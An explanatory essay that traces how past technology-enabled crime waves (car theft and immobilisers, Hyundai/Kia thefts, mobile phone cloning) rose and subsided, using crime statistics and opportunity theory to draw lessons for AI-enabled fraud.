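# How past technology-enabled crime waves rose and subsided, and what they suggest about AI-enabled fraud

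## How crime waves are measured and why they rise and fall

A technology-enabled crime wave is a sustained rise in one kind of crime after a new product or service makes that crime easier or more profitable. Earlier waves arose from cars that thieves could start without a key, mobile phones they could copy, email that cost nothing to send, and payment cards with a magnetic stripe. Fraud that uses artificial intelligence (AI) now looks like the next wave, as offenders use AI models to write messages, invent identities and imitate voices. Several of the earlier waves stopped growing, so this one may not keep growing either.

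Some types of crime in England and Wales have fallen over the long term, while others have risen. From its survey of victims, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that people and households suffered 2.7 million thefts in the year to June 2026, 77% fewer than at the peak in 1995. Computer misuse, which covers hacking and malicious software, is 54% below its level in the year to March 2017, although it rose 23% in the latest year. Fraud has risen 34% since 2017, to 4.5 million incidents.

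### Opportunity and the crime harvest

Opportunity theory explains such rises and falls mainly by the settings in which people commit crimes, and much less by offenders' character. Felson and Clarke (1998) brought the theory's strands together in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a paper for the British Home Office. In the strand most relevant here, a theft can happen only when a motivated offender encounters a suitable target in the absence of a capable guardian. The guardian is seldom a police officer, since a neighbour, doorman or colleague can fill the role just by being present.

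Crime can therefore rise without any increase in the number of offenders, if targets multiply or guardians leave. Felson and Clarke attribute the growth of burglary in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s to both changes. Household electronics became light enough to carry off, and more homes stood empty in the daytime as women took full-time jobs. They report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale.

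In fraud, the target is a person or an account with money to send. The guardian may be bank software that holds a payment, a phone company that blocks a call, or a daughter in the room. Offender and target no longer have to be in the same place, so a fraudster can reach far more targets than a burglar can.

Felson and Clarke also describe how a crime wave can end without any defence against it. Thefts of a product rise while it is spreading and fall once nearly everyone who wants one has one, as happened with pocket calculators. Payment fraud is unlikely to end this way, because money does not become too common to be worth stealing.

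The British criminologist Ken Pease described the same pattern from the designer's side, in three phases. A firm launches a product without considering crime. Offenders then find and exploit its weaknesses, in a period Pease called the crime harvest. Protection comes only after losses have mounted, and it is partial because so many unprotected units are already in use.

The initial carelessness about security has an economic cause. Lester (2001) points out in *Crime Reduction through Product Design* that security is usually not part of a product's purpose. Buyers will pay only a limited share of the price for it, they dislike features that slow them down or intrude on their privacy, and manufacturers design for buyers. Lester still considers protection built in from the start more effective than protection added later.

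A defence introduced late leaves some targets unprotected. In Britain, all new cars sold from 1971 had steering locks, and thieves then stole more of the older cars without them. A defence's coverage is the share of possible targets it protects at a given date, and steering lock coverage could grow only as fast as drivers replaced their cars.

Security fixes can also stop working as offenders adapt. When car makers introduced wireless immobilisers, which keep an engine from starting without the right key, thieves used scanners to copy the key's signal, and the makers had to switch to codes that change. The Police Foundation's *Modes of Prevention* (2026) compares this contest to the evolution of predators and prey, in which each side must keep adapting just to hold its position. But the paper also accepts that better home and vehicle security probably caused the steep falls in burglary and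 vehicle crime since the mid-1990s. Offenders who could in principle get around every new defence may still give up if doing so takes too much effort or money.

### The arithmetic of losses

Two short formulas make that last point precise. The first splits the losses from any fraud into three factors:

losses = attempts × share of targets who pay × average payment

The second is the condition under which an offender carries on:

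expected takings per attempt > cost per attempt + expected punishment per attempt

Expected takings are the share of targets who pay multiplied by the average payment. Expected punishment is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the amount the offender would pay to avoid the punishment.

A hypothetical gang makes 100,000 calls, and 0.1% of them, or 100, bring in $2,000 each. The gang takes $200,000, an average of $2.00 a call. If staff, phone lines and moving the money cost 50 cents a call, and the gang counts the risk of prison as another 50 cents, calls have to bring in more than $1.00 on average to be worth making.

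| Hypothetical case | Calls | Share who pay | Average payment | Losses | Takings per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 0.1% | $2,000 | $200,000 | $2.00 |
| Twice the calls | 200,000 | 0.1% | $2,000 | $400,000 | $2.00 |
| Fewer people pay | 100,000 | 0.04% | $2,000 | $80,000 | $0.80 |
| Smaller payments | 100,000 | 0.1% | $500 | $50,000 | $0.50 |

Doubling the calls doubles the losses but leaves the profit on each call unchanged, so a gang in this position will keep dialling until it runs out of staff or people to ring. The other two changes alter the profit on each call. If only 0.04% of people pay, the formula puts victims' losses at $80,000, but the gang loses 20 cents on every call. Once it notices, it stops calling, and victims' losses fall to zero. A defence can therefore work without protecting everyone if it pushes the gang's takings below its costs, which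 in this example happens when fewer than 0.05% of people pay.

The threshold can also move. If automation cuts the cost of a call from 50 cents to 5, each call needs to bring in only 55 cents, and the campaign with the 0.04% response rate is profitable again. A technology can therefore restart a wave without making callers more persuasive.

Real offenders do not know their figures this exactly, and their costs differ, so a real wave shrinks gradually instead of ending all at once as it does in the example. The factors also affect one another. A gang that calls more people reaches less promising targets, and a larger demand scares off some people who would have paid.

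In British card fraud, the number of cases has risen while the average loss per case has fallen. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from the trade body UK Finance, the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. Between 2016 and 2025, the number of cases roughly doubled, from 1.82 million to 3.78 million, while total losses fell slightly, from £618.1 million to £594.9 million. Whether this looks like a crime wave therefore depends on whether it is measured by cases or by total losses.

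### Displacement

When a crime is no longer worthwhile, an offender may switch to a different target, method, place, time or kind of crime. This is called displacement, and the usual objection to any defence is that displacement will cancel its gains. Felson and Clarke reply that offenders switch only when the benefits of the alternative outweigh its drawbacks, as with the original crime. They cite a Dutch review of 55 studies that looked for displacement. There was no sign of it in 22 of them, and in the other 33 some crime moved, but always less than the defence had prevented.

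It is easy to mistake a new fraud for an old one that has moved. Passengers on the London Underground used to cheat ticket machines with 10p coins wrapped in silver foil, which the machines accepted as 50p. After the operator modified the machines, fake £1 coins appeared, and officials concluded that the fraud had merely moved. But the new fakes required copper pipe, solder and some skill, they appeared at different stations, and they stayed below 3,500 a month, compared with nearly 95,000 a month for the foil coins at their peak.

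In 1980, Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet, which made a thief without one conspicuous. Motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 that year to 54,208 in 1986. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000 over the same period, and bicycle thefts rose for two years and then fell below their 1980 level.

Sometimes the benefit of a security measure spreads beyond the places it protects. After the University of Surrey installed a camera over its car parks, theft and vandalism fell from 138 incidents a year to 65, and fell just as much in the one car park the camera did not cover properly. Felson and Clarke expect such effects to fade as offenders learn where they actually risk being caught.

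How much of this applies to fraud is uncertain. Felson and Clarke advocate this kind of prevention, most of their examples concern physical places, and researchers can find displacement only where they look. A motorcycle thief needs new skills to steal cars, but a phone fraudster whose script stops working can try another the same afternoon or call another country. Displacement is therefore likely to be greater for fraud than for the crimes in the Dutch review, and a fall in one type of fraud is weak evidence of success until researchers have checked whether similar types have risen.

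### Four ways of counting

Checking them means relying on figures that each miss part of the crime.

Police records contain only the crimes that victims report and the authorities log. In the year to June 2026, victims in England and Wales made 348,944 reports directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service. That is about one report for every thirteen of the 4.5 million frauds estimated by the ONS survey. The comparison is rough because the survey includes incidents from as far back as July 2024.

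Recorded crime also changes when organisations change how they report or record it. Fraud reports that UK Finance passed to the service rose 79% in the same year, to around a million, mainly because its member firms participated more actively. A new reporting system, in use since December 2025, accounts for some of the 15% rise in direct reports.

Changes in how police classify offences also affect recorded crime. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified to police forces that a thief who threatens a shop worker has committed robbery of business property. Recorded robberies of that kind then rose 67%. This was the main reason total recorded robbery rose 10% in a year when robberies of individuals fell 7%.

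Victim surveys avoid these problems by asking a sample of people what happened to them, whether or not they told anyone. The ONS survey has covered fraud only since the year to March 2017. It leaves out tourists and people in care homes, student halls and prisons. It also leaves out businesses, so it misses firms that pay false invoices. The ONS reports a response rate of 48% for the year to March 2026, and the estimates will be biased if the people who decline differ from those who answer.

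Sampling error in the survey hides small changes and makes estimates for rare crimes unreliable. The sample includes so few robbery victims that ONS prefers police figures for robbery. The same would hold for virtual kidnapping, in which a criminal demands a ransom for someone who has not been kidnapped. The survey also counts frauds in which the victim lost nothing. Of 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, ONS estimates that about 3 million involved a loss and that victims were fully reimbursed in 2.1 million of those, leaving roughly 900,000 in which they were not.

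Industry figures come from the firms that handle the payments, so they do not depend on a victim's memory. But UK Finance counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so one person with two defrauded cards counts as two cases. The count excludes failed attempts, and the gross loss figures include money the bank later recovers.

UK Finance records a loss when the firm confirms the fraud. Victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what has happened, so part of any year's rise comes from fraud committed in earlier years. UK Finance also campaigns for technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of fraud, so its commentary should be treated with more caution than its counts. Its total of 4.06 million cases for 2025 is close to the survey's 4.5 million incidents largely by coincidence, because the two count different things.

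Voluntary complaints are the least precise of the four measures. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) runs the best-known collection in the United States. Some people file more than once, analysts can later revise a complaint's crime type and loss, and each complaint gets only one crime type (IC3, 2026). The romance fraud category also includes callers who pose as a grandchild in trouble, so its total does not separate the two.

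The label "AI related" means only that the complaint refers to AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the first annual count under that label as 22,364 complaints and $893 million. That count therefore depends on what victims noticed or suspected. Victims' willingness to complain also changes. If 5% of victims complain one year and 7% the next, complaints rise by 40% even if the amount of crime stays the same.

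### Totals and rates

Even a perfect count of crimes can mislead if the number of targets is growing. A country with 20 million vehicles, where thieves take 10 in every thousand each year, has 200,000 thefts a year. If it later has 30 million vehicles and thieves take 8 in every thousand, annual thefts rise to 240,000 even though each owner's risk has fallen by a fifth.

British card fraud has followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Losses rose 8% between 2023 and 2025, from £551.3 million to £594.9 million, while UK Finance's ratio of fraud to card spending edged down from 5.8p to 5.7p in every £100, which implies that spending grew by about a tenth. Since 2016, the ratio has fallen by about a third, from 8.4p, while losses have fallen by only 4%.

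The total measures the harm, and the rate comes closer to measuring how well each pound or vehicle is protected. But the rate can fall even when protection hasn't improved. If people start using cards for small, low-risk purchases they used to make in cash, card spending grows faster than fraud and the rate falls, even though a thief with a stolen card number is as likely to succeed as before.

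## Car theft and the electronic immobiliser

In Britain, criminals' use of cars caused alarm decades before car theft was a common crime. Between the world wars, newspapers wrote of the "motor bandit", typically a thief who smashed a shop window and sped away with the goods while the police struggled to keep up. According to an article on The Conversation, speakers at a conference of chief constables noted that the press exaggerated such stories and sometimes invented them, so the coverage is a poor guide to how common the raids were.

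Cars affected crime more as something to steal. In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a study for the Home Office, Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) traced vehicle theft and security in England and Wales from the first cars onwards. Police recorded few thefts in the first half of the twentieth century, although until 1968 they left out cars that their owners got back. Thefts grew along with car ownership in the 1950s and 1960s. Governments in Europe and the United States then began to require steering locks, which stop the wheel from turning without the key.

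### Steering locks

West Germany made steering locks compulsory in 1961 on every car, including those already on the road. Thefts fell 20% in three years. They then rose again, but only about as fast as the number of vehicles, so the risk to each car stayed roughly level. Some thieves seem to have moved to motorcycles, and thefts from inside cars carried on as before.

In Britain, where the 1971 rule covered only new cars, the number of thefts did not fall. The locks took effect slowly, and by the late 1970s thefts were rising in step with the number of vehicles rather than faster, as they had earlier. Morgan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two countries to coverage, since the same device reached all German cars at once but British cars only gradually. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but the German fall came soon after the rule, and British thieves' shift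 to older cars, which the rule did not cover, also supports this explanation.

### The peak of 1993

Steering locks did not stop thieves for long. In a 1992 study of car thieves from Greater Manchester, 20% said they could get into a car and drive it away within 30 seconds, and another 18% said they needed up to a minute. Yet by then many cars had central locking or an alarm, and drivers had become more careful. Researchers who tried doors in car parks found 22% of cars unlocked in 1971 and 4% in 1992.

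Recorded vehicle thefts in England and Wales rose by about half between 1989 and 1991 and peaked at 597,519 in 1993. By 2013 they had fallen 87% to 75,330, although there were millions more vehicles on the road. These are among the most reliable crime figures. More than 90% of victims report a stolen vehicle, probably because insurers require it, so police records and the victim survey agree closely.

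Theft for money accounted for most of the rise. More than 80% of the growth between 1987 and 1993 came from cases where the owner never got the vehicle back or got it back with items missing. Joyriding was common throughout but does not seem to have grown.

Car makers had long resisted calls for better security, and in the 1960s and 1970s American firms blamed theft on careless owners. *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* (Brown, 2013) describes how the British government increased the pressure. In 1992 the Home Secretary met the manufacturers and threatened to name those whose models were stolen most often. The Home Office published its first Car Theft Index that year. A 1995 European Union directive required an electronic immobiliser on every new car from October 1998.

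The index probably mattered less than the law. Morgan and colleagues point out that European countries without an index protected their cars just as quickly, while the United States, which had published theft rankings since the 1980s, was slower.

### How an immobiliser works

An electronic immobiliser disables two or more electrical circuits that the engine needs, such as the ignition or fuel pump circuits. A transponder in the key sends a weak radio signal carrying an encrypted code, and a receiver near the ignition lock restores the circuits only when it picks up the right code. This prevents a thief from starting the engine by forcing the lock and joining the ignition wires, which was the usual method with older cars.

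Nearly every car thief has to start the engine and drive away. Starting the engine is therefore a chokepoint, a step that most offenders must go through and that a few organisations, here the car makers, can block. Theft from cars has no such step. A thief who wants the contents can get in through a door, window, boot or bonnet, and one who wants an outside part doesn't need to get in at all. In the late 1980s, for example, Beastie Boys fans took to wearing stolen Volkswagen badges, and press reports from the time describe dealers handing out hundreds of free replacements a day.

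Morgan and colleagues cite an analysis of the crime survey for 2001 to 2007, which found that thieves took the best-protected cars up to 25 times less often than cars with no security, but stole from them only about six and a half times less often. Part of each gap may have other causes, since owners of secure cars may also live in safer areas or park more carefully.

Drivers do not have to switch an immobiliser on, and most do not know they have one. The immobiliser made cars harder to steal but left the expected punishment about the same. Detection rates for vehicle crime hardly changed as such crime rose and fell, and in 2014/15 only 5% of recorded vehicle thefts in England and Wales led to a charge.

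Brown counts 16 studies of immobilisers in Australia, Britain, Germany and the United States. Fifteen found that immobilisers reduced theft, but many of the 16 compared cars that also differed in other ways. The quality of the device also mattered. In 2000, among Australian cars registered after 1991, thieves took 29 per 10,000 cars with an immobiliser that met the national standard, 48 per 10,000 with no immobiliser, and 53 per 10,000 with a non-standard one.

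### Seven countries at half coverage

An immobiliser can work well on each car that has one and still have little effect on national crime while most cars lack it. Morgan and colleagues compared seven nations to find out when the devices began to make a difference. Immobilisers first appeared on new models in all seven between 1989 and 1992, and then spread slowly. In Britain, about 8% of cars at any time were less than a year old, and the average car was about seven years old. Across the seven nations, immobilisers took between 8 and 14 years to reach half of all vehicles.

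The table gives their figures for recorded vehicle thefts in the five years before and after that point, with burglaries for comparison.

| Nation | Immobilisers required on new vehicles | Half of vehicles covered (estimate) | Vehicle thefts, five years before | Vehicle thefts, five years after | Burglaries, five years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1998 | 2000 | −33% | −41% | −29% |
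| Scotland | 1998 | 2000 | −31% | −35% | −33% |
| Netherlands | 1998 | 2000 | −5% | −44% | +5% |
| Sweden | 1998 | 2000 | +9% | −39% | −16% |
| Australia | 2001 | 2000 | +9% | −46% | −40% |
| United States | Never | 2006 | −2% | −34% | −4% |
| Canada | 2007 | 2006 | −6% | −46% | −24% |

Before half of cars had immobilisers, thefts were rising in some places and falling in others. Afterwards thefts fell by 34% to 46% in all of them, and the fall came about six years later in North America, where immobilisers had spread more slowly. A general decline in crime would not easily explain that pattern. In the United States, burglaries fell by only 4% while vehicle thefts fell by 34%, and in the Netherlands burglaries rose.

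The British figures are less striking, because thefts there had already fallen by about a third in the five years before half coverage. The coverage dates are also uncertain. The researchers had so little information on Sweden that they assumed it had followed its neighbours. Two other research teams put American coverage at only about 30% in 2010, and if they are right, American thefts fell long before half the vehicles had the device. Half coverage only roughly marks when the effect became large, and the true threshold may vary by country.

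Displacement is the most likely reason for the delay. While plenty of unprotected cars remain, a thief who cannot start one car can try an older one. Australian thefts kept rising until 2001, although almost half of the country's cars had immobilisers by 2000. In the Netherlands, van Ours and Vollaard found that immobilisers cut the theft rate of cars that had them by 72%. Extra thefts of older cars cancelled more than a third of that gain, which left a net reduction of 46%. Thieves have fewer older cars to steal as owners scrap them.

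Laws sped up the spread of immobilisers, in part before taking effect. By 1996, two years before the European deadline, immobilisers were standard on 95% of new British-made models. Half of Canada's vehicles already had them when the country's law came in, so that law can have done little more than complete their spread.

None of the seven nations required immobilisers on all existing cars, as West Germany had done with steering locks. The state of Western Australia came closest. It subsidised immobilisers for older cars from 1997 and made them compulsory from 1999, on used cars as well as new ones. Brown cites an evaluation that credits the scheme with reducing thefts by 8% a year. Thieves took 74 in every 10,000 older cars fitted with a standard immobiliser under the voluntary scheme, compared with 110 in every 10,000 cars of similar age without one. Owners who volunteered may have been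 more careful in other ways, but the comparison suggests that governments could have reduced thefts of old cars by getting immobilisers fitted to them, instead of waiting for the cars to be scrapped.

### How much of the fall immobilisers explain

Immobilisers probably did not start the fall in car theft in England and Wales. In 1993 only about 5% of British vehicles had one, and these were the newest, which thieves tended to leave alone. If immobilisers reduced theft by 46%, the Dutch net effect, protecting 5% of vehicles would prevent about 2% of thefts, but recorded thefts fell 35% in the next five years.

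Early in the decline, thefts of cars without immobilisers fell too. Between 1996 and 1997, theft rates dropped 17% for cars built in the 1990s and 16% for older ones. Burglary peaked in the same year as vehicle theft and then fell at a similar pace for the rest of the decade. Something else must have been reducing several kinds of theft at once. Morgan and colleagues list drug epidemics, the economy, policing and imprisonment as possible causes but do not settle on one.

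The pattern changed around 2000. Theft rates stayed low for cars built after the early 1990s, while some older cars became more attractive to thieves. The share of cars first registered in 1990 that were stolen each year rose from about 2% in 1997 to more than 3% in 2003. Over the 2000s, vehicle thefts fell by an average of 11% a year and burglaries by 5%. The decline was also much more uniform across the 42 police forces studied. Twenty-three of them recorded a rise in vehicle theft from 1991 to 1995, but none did from 2001 to 2005 or from 2006 to 2010.

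Morgan and colleagues tentatively conclude that immobilisers account for between a quarter and a half of the fall in vehicle theft, based on two rough calculations. The first used burglary as a guide to how vehicle theft would have changed without immobilisers, and attributed 23% of the fall to them. The second applied the Dutch net effect to each year's estimated immobiliser coverage, and attributed 43% of the fall to them, or about four million thefts prevented over two decades.

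The lower result assumes that immobilisers had no effect on burglary, so it is too low if they reduced burglary as well. The higher result assumes that, without immobilisers, thefts per vehicle would have stayed at their 1991 level, which was close to the peak.

### The security hypothesis

The cause of the rest of the fall is disputed, as is the cause of the wider fall in crime. Total crime in the England and Wales survey fell by about 60% between 1995 and 2013/14, and many other rich countries also saw large falls. Farrell, Tilley and colleagues argue in *The Crime Drop and the Security Hypothesis* that more and better security was a main cause. Explanations based on a fall in the number of likely offenders fail what they call the phone theft test. If fewer people were inclined to steal, phone theft and online crime should not have risen while burglary and car theft fell. Changes in opportunity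 can explain both the rise in some crimes and the fall in others.

They reason that if better locks and immobilisers caused the fall in car theft, amateurs should have given up more readily than professionals. In England and Wales, thefts in which the owner recovered the car, many of them for joyriding or a ride home, fell by three-quarters between 1995 and 2006/07, while thefts in which the car was never recovered fell by just over half. In Australia, the falls were 60% and 15% respectively. The method of entry also changed as expected, with most of the British decline coming from thefts in which the thief forced a door lock.

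A fall in car theft might also reduce other crimes, in two ways. Stealing a car is often an early offence in a criminal career, so a teenager who fails at it may never go on to other crimes. Thieves also use stolen cars to commit burglaries and other crimes, which are harder without them.

Morgan and colleagues doubt that these mechanisms could have been strong enough. Vehicle theft made up only 3% of the crimes in the survey at the peak, and fewer than one car in ten had an immobiliser when crime in general began to fall. In the United States, burglary peaked in 1980, eleven years before vehicle theft did. Australia was the only country where burglary changed course at the time immobilisers had their largest effect on car theft.

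Farrell and Brown (2016), in *On the Origins of the Crime Drop*, answer the objection about timing by dating the improvement in car security to the mid-1980s, by which time manufacturers had begun to improve it on some popular models with high theft rates. The first Car Theft Index report estimated that this cut thefts of the Ford Escort Mark 3 by 65% to 70%, and thefts of two versions of the Ford Fiesta by 38% to 48%. Thieves concentrated on a few models, so protecting those could reduce total thefts by more than one would expect from the number of cars protected. Farrell and Brown also find that growth in thefts from vehicles slowed from 1987, and growth in thefts of vehicles from 1991, as they would expect if security was spreading gradually.

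The estimates for individual models are good evidence that some security worked before immobilisers arrived. The slowdown is weaker evidence, because the survey ran only every few years at the time and cannot reliably date a change to 1987. Police-recorded thefts from vehicles rose 52% between 1989 and 1992, while central locking and alarms were spreading, although some of that increase came from victims becoming more willing to report thefts.

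Better security therefore explains the fall in car theft after 2000 well, but the fall in the 1990s only partly. It plausibly contributed to the general decline in crime too, but evidence from car theft alone cannot establish that. Burglary provides separate evidence, because forced entry through doors and windows accounted for most of its decline, as we would expect if better locks were the cause. But household locks had been improving gradually since before burglary peaked, so it is unclear why burglary switched so abruptly from rising to falling when it did.

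### Stolen keys and relayed signals

An immobiliser does not stop a thief who has the key. In the England and Wales survey, the share of vehicle thefts in which the offender used a key rose from 9% in 1995 to 46% in 2013/14, and the share involving a forced lock fell from 65% to 18%. Some thieves broke into houses to get the keys.

Much of this change in shares occurred because other thefts disappeared. Farrell, Tilley and colleagues found that the number of thefts with keys fell 47% between 1993 and 2006/07, because car theft as a whole was falling so fast. The displacement was smaller than the reduction, but each displaced theft could do more harm, since a burglary or robbery for the keys can bring the thief face to face with the owner.

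Thieves could also turn to motorcycles, which they could carry off without starting the engine. Car thefts in London fell by about 2,800 between 2012 and 2014, while motorcycle thefts rose by about 2,900. Morgan and colleagues found no direct evidence that the same thieves had switched.

Keyless cars later let thieves use an owner's key without taking it. These cars unlock and start when they detect the owner's key fob nearby. In a relay theft, one thief holds a device close to the house to pick up the fob's signal, and a second device beside the car repeats it. The car receives a genuine code, so encrypting the code does not help. A defence has to verify that the fob is close, or stop it transmitting when the owner is not using it.

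In 2016 Morgan and colleagues reported that tools for defeating immobilisers were easy to buy online, but theft rates showed little sign of widespread use. They suggested that there might be fewer would-be thieves, or that having to buy equipment in advance put off opportunists. They were most worried by the possibility that word of the tools had not yet spread.

Canada's experience suggests they were right to worry. The country has required immobilisers on new vehicles since 2007, so most of its cars should have had one by the 2020s, yet thefts rose for years. Tsui (2026) reports in *Canada's Car Theft Epidemic Is Starting To Cool Off* that thefts are now falling.

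### Hyundai and Kia in the United States

American thieves found newer cars that they could still steal by the old methods. Immobilisers were standard on only 17% of Hyundai and Kia's 2011 models, compared with 92% of other makers' models, according to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

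Before 2020, insurance claims for theft of the two makes were close to the national average. During the COVID-19 pandemic, videos showing how to steal the cars spread on social media. The IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (2021), estimated that the two makes' theft claim rate in Wisconsin was more than 30 times higher in 2021 than in 2019. Nationally, the rate in the second half of 2023 was more than 11 times the rate in the first half of 2020. The weakness had existed for years but few thieves had exploited it, so this crime harvest began when the method became common knowledge.

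In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a software update that prevents the car from starting without the key in the ignition. The latest analysis, the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), covers claims in 2023 and 2024. After adjustment for differences in model, driver and location, updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars without the update, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves damaged the cars before finding that they would not start.

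Unlike a factory-fitted immobiliser, the update takes effect only if the driver locks the car with the fob, and many people use the switch on the door instead. By December 2024, almost two years after the launch, only 41% of the eligible Hyundais in the institute's database had the update.

Theft claims fell by more than that coverage would suggest. By the end of 2024, they were 71% below their mid-2023 peak for eligible Hyundais and 68% below it for eligible Kias. Claims also fell for cars without the update, which the Highway Loss Data Institute takes as a sign that thieves were losing interest in both makes. Eligible cars still had about 10 or 11 claims a year per 1,000, compared with fewer than 3 for cars of all makes from the same model years.

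The national total has fallen too. Americans reported 1,020,729 vehicle thefts in 2023 (News 12's *AAA*, 2026) and 659,880 in 2025, after annual falls of 17% and then 23% (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). Over the same period, Hyundai and Kia's share of thefts dropped from 21% to 14% (Insurance Journal, 2026).

These figures imply that thefts of the two makes fell by roughly 122,000, from about 214,000 to 92,000. Thefts of all other makes fell by about 239,000, or 30%. Even if the software update caused the entire drop in Hyundai and Kia thefts, that drop was only about a third of the national decline.

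Thefts kept falling in 2026. U.S. vehicle thefts fell 21% in the first half of the year compared with the same period of 2025, according to the National Insurance Crime Bureau's *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Fall 21% in First Half of 2026* (2026). In the Netherlands, car thefts fell 9% over the same months, to 3,476, while moped thefts rose 10%, according to Nieuws.nl's *Minder auto's gestolen in H1 2026* (2026). Verisk's *Lower claims volume in 2025 masks shifting risks*, an analysis of insurance claims, found that theft in the United States was increasingly concentrated on particular models, including some made by Infiniti, Acura, Hyundai and Kia.

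## Cloned mobile phones, robocalls and false caller numbers

In the late 1990s, American phone companies almost eliminated mobile phone cloning within a few years of its peak. They have had much less success against robocalls, automated calls that often display a false number. Americans still receive more than four billion a month. In both waves, offenders exploited networks that accepted an identifying number without checking that the caller had the right to use it.

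### How thieves copied phones

Commercial mobile service began in the United States in 1983, on analogue networks. Whenever a phone was on, even between calls, it regularly broadcast its telephone number and a manufacturer's serial number, both unencrypted. The network used these numbers to locate the phone and identify the account to bill. In what became known as cloning, a thief with a suitable receiver could record both numbers and program them into another phone, whose calls were then billed to the victim.

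The Secret Service showed Congress how easy it was to clone a phone at a hearing in September 1997, published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Cellular Telephone Fraud* (1997). A scanner in the hearing room picked up the numbers of 86 phones in about an hour. Agent Mary Riley copied a colleague's phone in about 30 seconds, using a box that sold for around $1,000 on the street. The chairman then made a call on the copy.

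Cloners collected numbers near busy highways, tunnels and airports. Many of their customers were drug dealers, who wanted phones that police could not trace to them and sometimes threw a phone away after a day. Other cloners sold international calls. One man in West Palm Beach, Florida, used stolen account numbers to connect calls for customers in the Middle East. Accomplices stole the numbers in New York and sent them to him by express mail every day. Agents seized about 26,000 numbers when they arrested him.

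### How the carriers stopped cloning

Carriers did not charge customers for calls made on cloned phones, so they bore the losses, although they passed some of the cost on in their prices. Every clone had to connect to a carrier's network, and carriers tried several defences at that point.

Some carriers asked customers to enter a personal identification number before each call, but thieves' scanners could pick that up too. Usage profiling worked better. Software compared each call with the customer's habits and looked for pairs of calls that one person could not have made, such as one from New York at 1:00 p.m. and another from Miami at 1:20. Profiling usually took a day or two to expose a clone, so it limited losses but didn't prevent them.

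Radio fingerprinting could stop calls from cloned phones as they began. Every handset's transmitter has slight peculiarities, which carriers recorded for each customer's phone. If a call used a customer's identifying numbers but its signal didn't match the record, the network cut it off. The industry reported that this reduced cloning by up to 80% in some large cities.

Authentication removed the underlying weakness. The phone and the network share a secret key, which the phone never transmits. When someone makes a call, the network sends the phone a new random number. Both sides combine that number with the key in the same calculation, and the network connects the call only if the two results match. An eavesdropper who records the exchange cannot reuse it, because the network will send a different number next time. Digital networks also encrypted their signals, which made scanners much less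 useful.

In September 1997 only about 30% of phones in service could support authentication, yet the industry said it had already cut its losses dramatically. Car immobilisers, by contrast, had their largest effect only after about half of all vehicles had one. The difference probably arose because profiling and fingerprinting ran on the carriers' own equipment and protected every phone on a network at once. Carriers did not have to wait for customers to replace old handsets.

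Protection still varied by place. A Secret Service witness told the House Judiciary Committee that cloning was moving to smaller markets as carriers in the cities installed defences. Some small carriers had little reason to do the same. In an interview for *IS WIRELESS FRAUD ON THE DECLINE?* (Gregson, 1999), Tom McClure, who ran fraud prevention at the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association (CTIA), asked why a carrier would spend $10,000 on equipment to fix a $2,000 problem. That choice also cost larger carriers money, because thieves could use clones of their customers' phones in the unprotected markets.

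Congress also made cloners easier to prosecute. Federal law had required proof that someone with cloning equipment intended to defraud. A Kentucky jury acquitted a man who openly advertised cloned phones for $150 each, because he did not believe the service was illegal. From April 1998, possessing the equipment was a crime if the owner knew what it was for. The change may have helped keep cloning down, but it came too late to have started the decline. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Wireless Telephone Protection Act* (1998), a February report on the bill, the industry already expected lower losses for 1997, largely because of its own technology.

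### What cloning cost

Estimates of the losses show a rise and then a fall, but the amounts differ widely. *Attacks on Cellular Systems* (Ko), a paper from the research arm of the phone company GTE, gives figures for the early years. A web page by Senator Jon Kyl, who sponsored the 1998 law, gives higher ones (Kyl, *Cellular Telephone Protection Act*). All the figures in the table originally came from the industry and cover every kind of wireless fraud, most of which was cloning until about 1997.

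| Year | Estimated losses | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $365 million | Ko |
| 1995 | At least $500 million | Ko |
| 1995 | $800 million | Kyl |
| 1996 | $650 million | House Judiciary Committee, hearing |
| 1996 | $710 million | House Judiciary Committee, report |
| 1996 | More than $800 million | Gregson |
| 1998 | Less than $300 million | Kyl |
| 1998 | About $150 million | Gregson |

The estimates overlap too much to show whether losses peaked in 1995 or 1996. But even the lowest figure for 1996 and the highest for 1998 imply that losses fell by more than half in two years.

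Part of the fall may be due to cheaper calls. Michelle Wheeler of Lightbridge, which sold fraud-prevention services, told Gregson that the number of incidents was not falling and that lower airtime prices made each one cost less. Lightbridge had an interest in keeping carriers worried, but the point about prices is sound. Price cuts alone cannot easily explain the whole drop, because prices would have had to fall by about 80% in two years to produce CTIA's figures.

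Growth in the industry also made the improvement look larger. A fraud manager at the carrier AirTouch told the trade publication RCR Wireless that losses had fallen 62% since 1996, from $840 million to $450 million. The dollar amount fell only 46%, and the 62% is the drop in losses as a share of revenue, from 4% to 1.5%.

### The move to subscription fraud

A thief who can no longer clone a phone can commit subscription fraud, which means opening an account under a false name and never paying the bill. This requires no radio equipment. A Drug Enforcement Administration official told the 1997 hearing that people were already doing it. Another article in RCR Wireless quotes an industry specialist who thought thieves were by then putting most of their effort into subscription fraud, because cloning was no longer profitable on digital networks.

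By CTIA's figures, subscription fraud replaced only a small part of the earlier losses. It accounted for about $75 million in 1998, half of that year's losses from all wireless fraud, which had fallen by roughly $650 million since 1996. The industry later estimated subscription fraud at more than $150 million a year, still far below the 1996 total.

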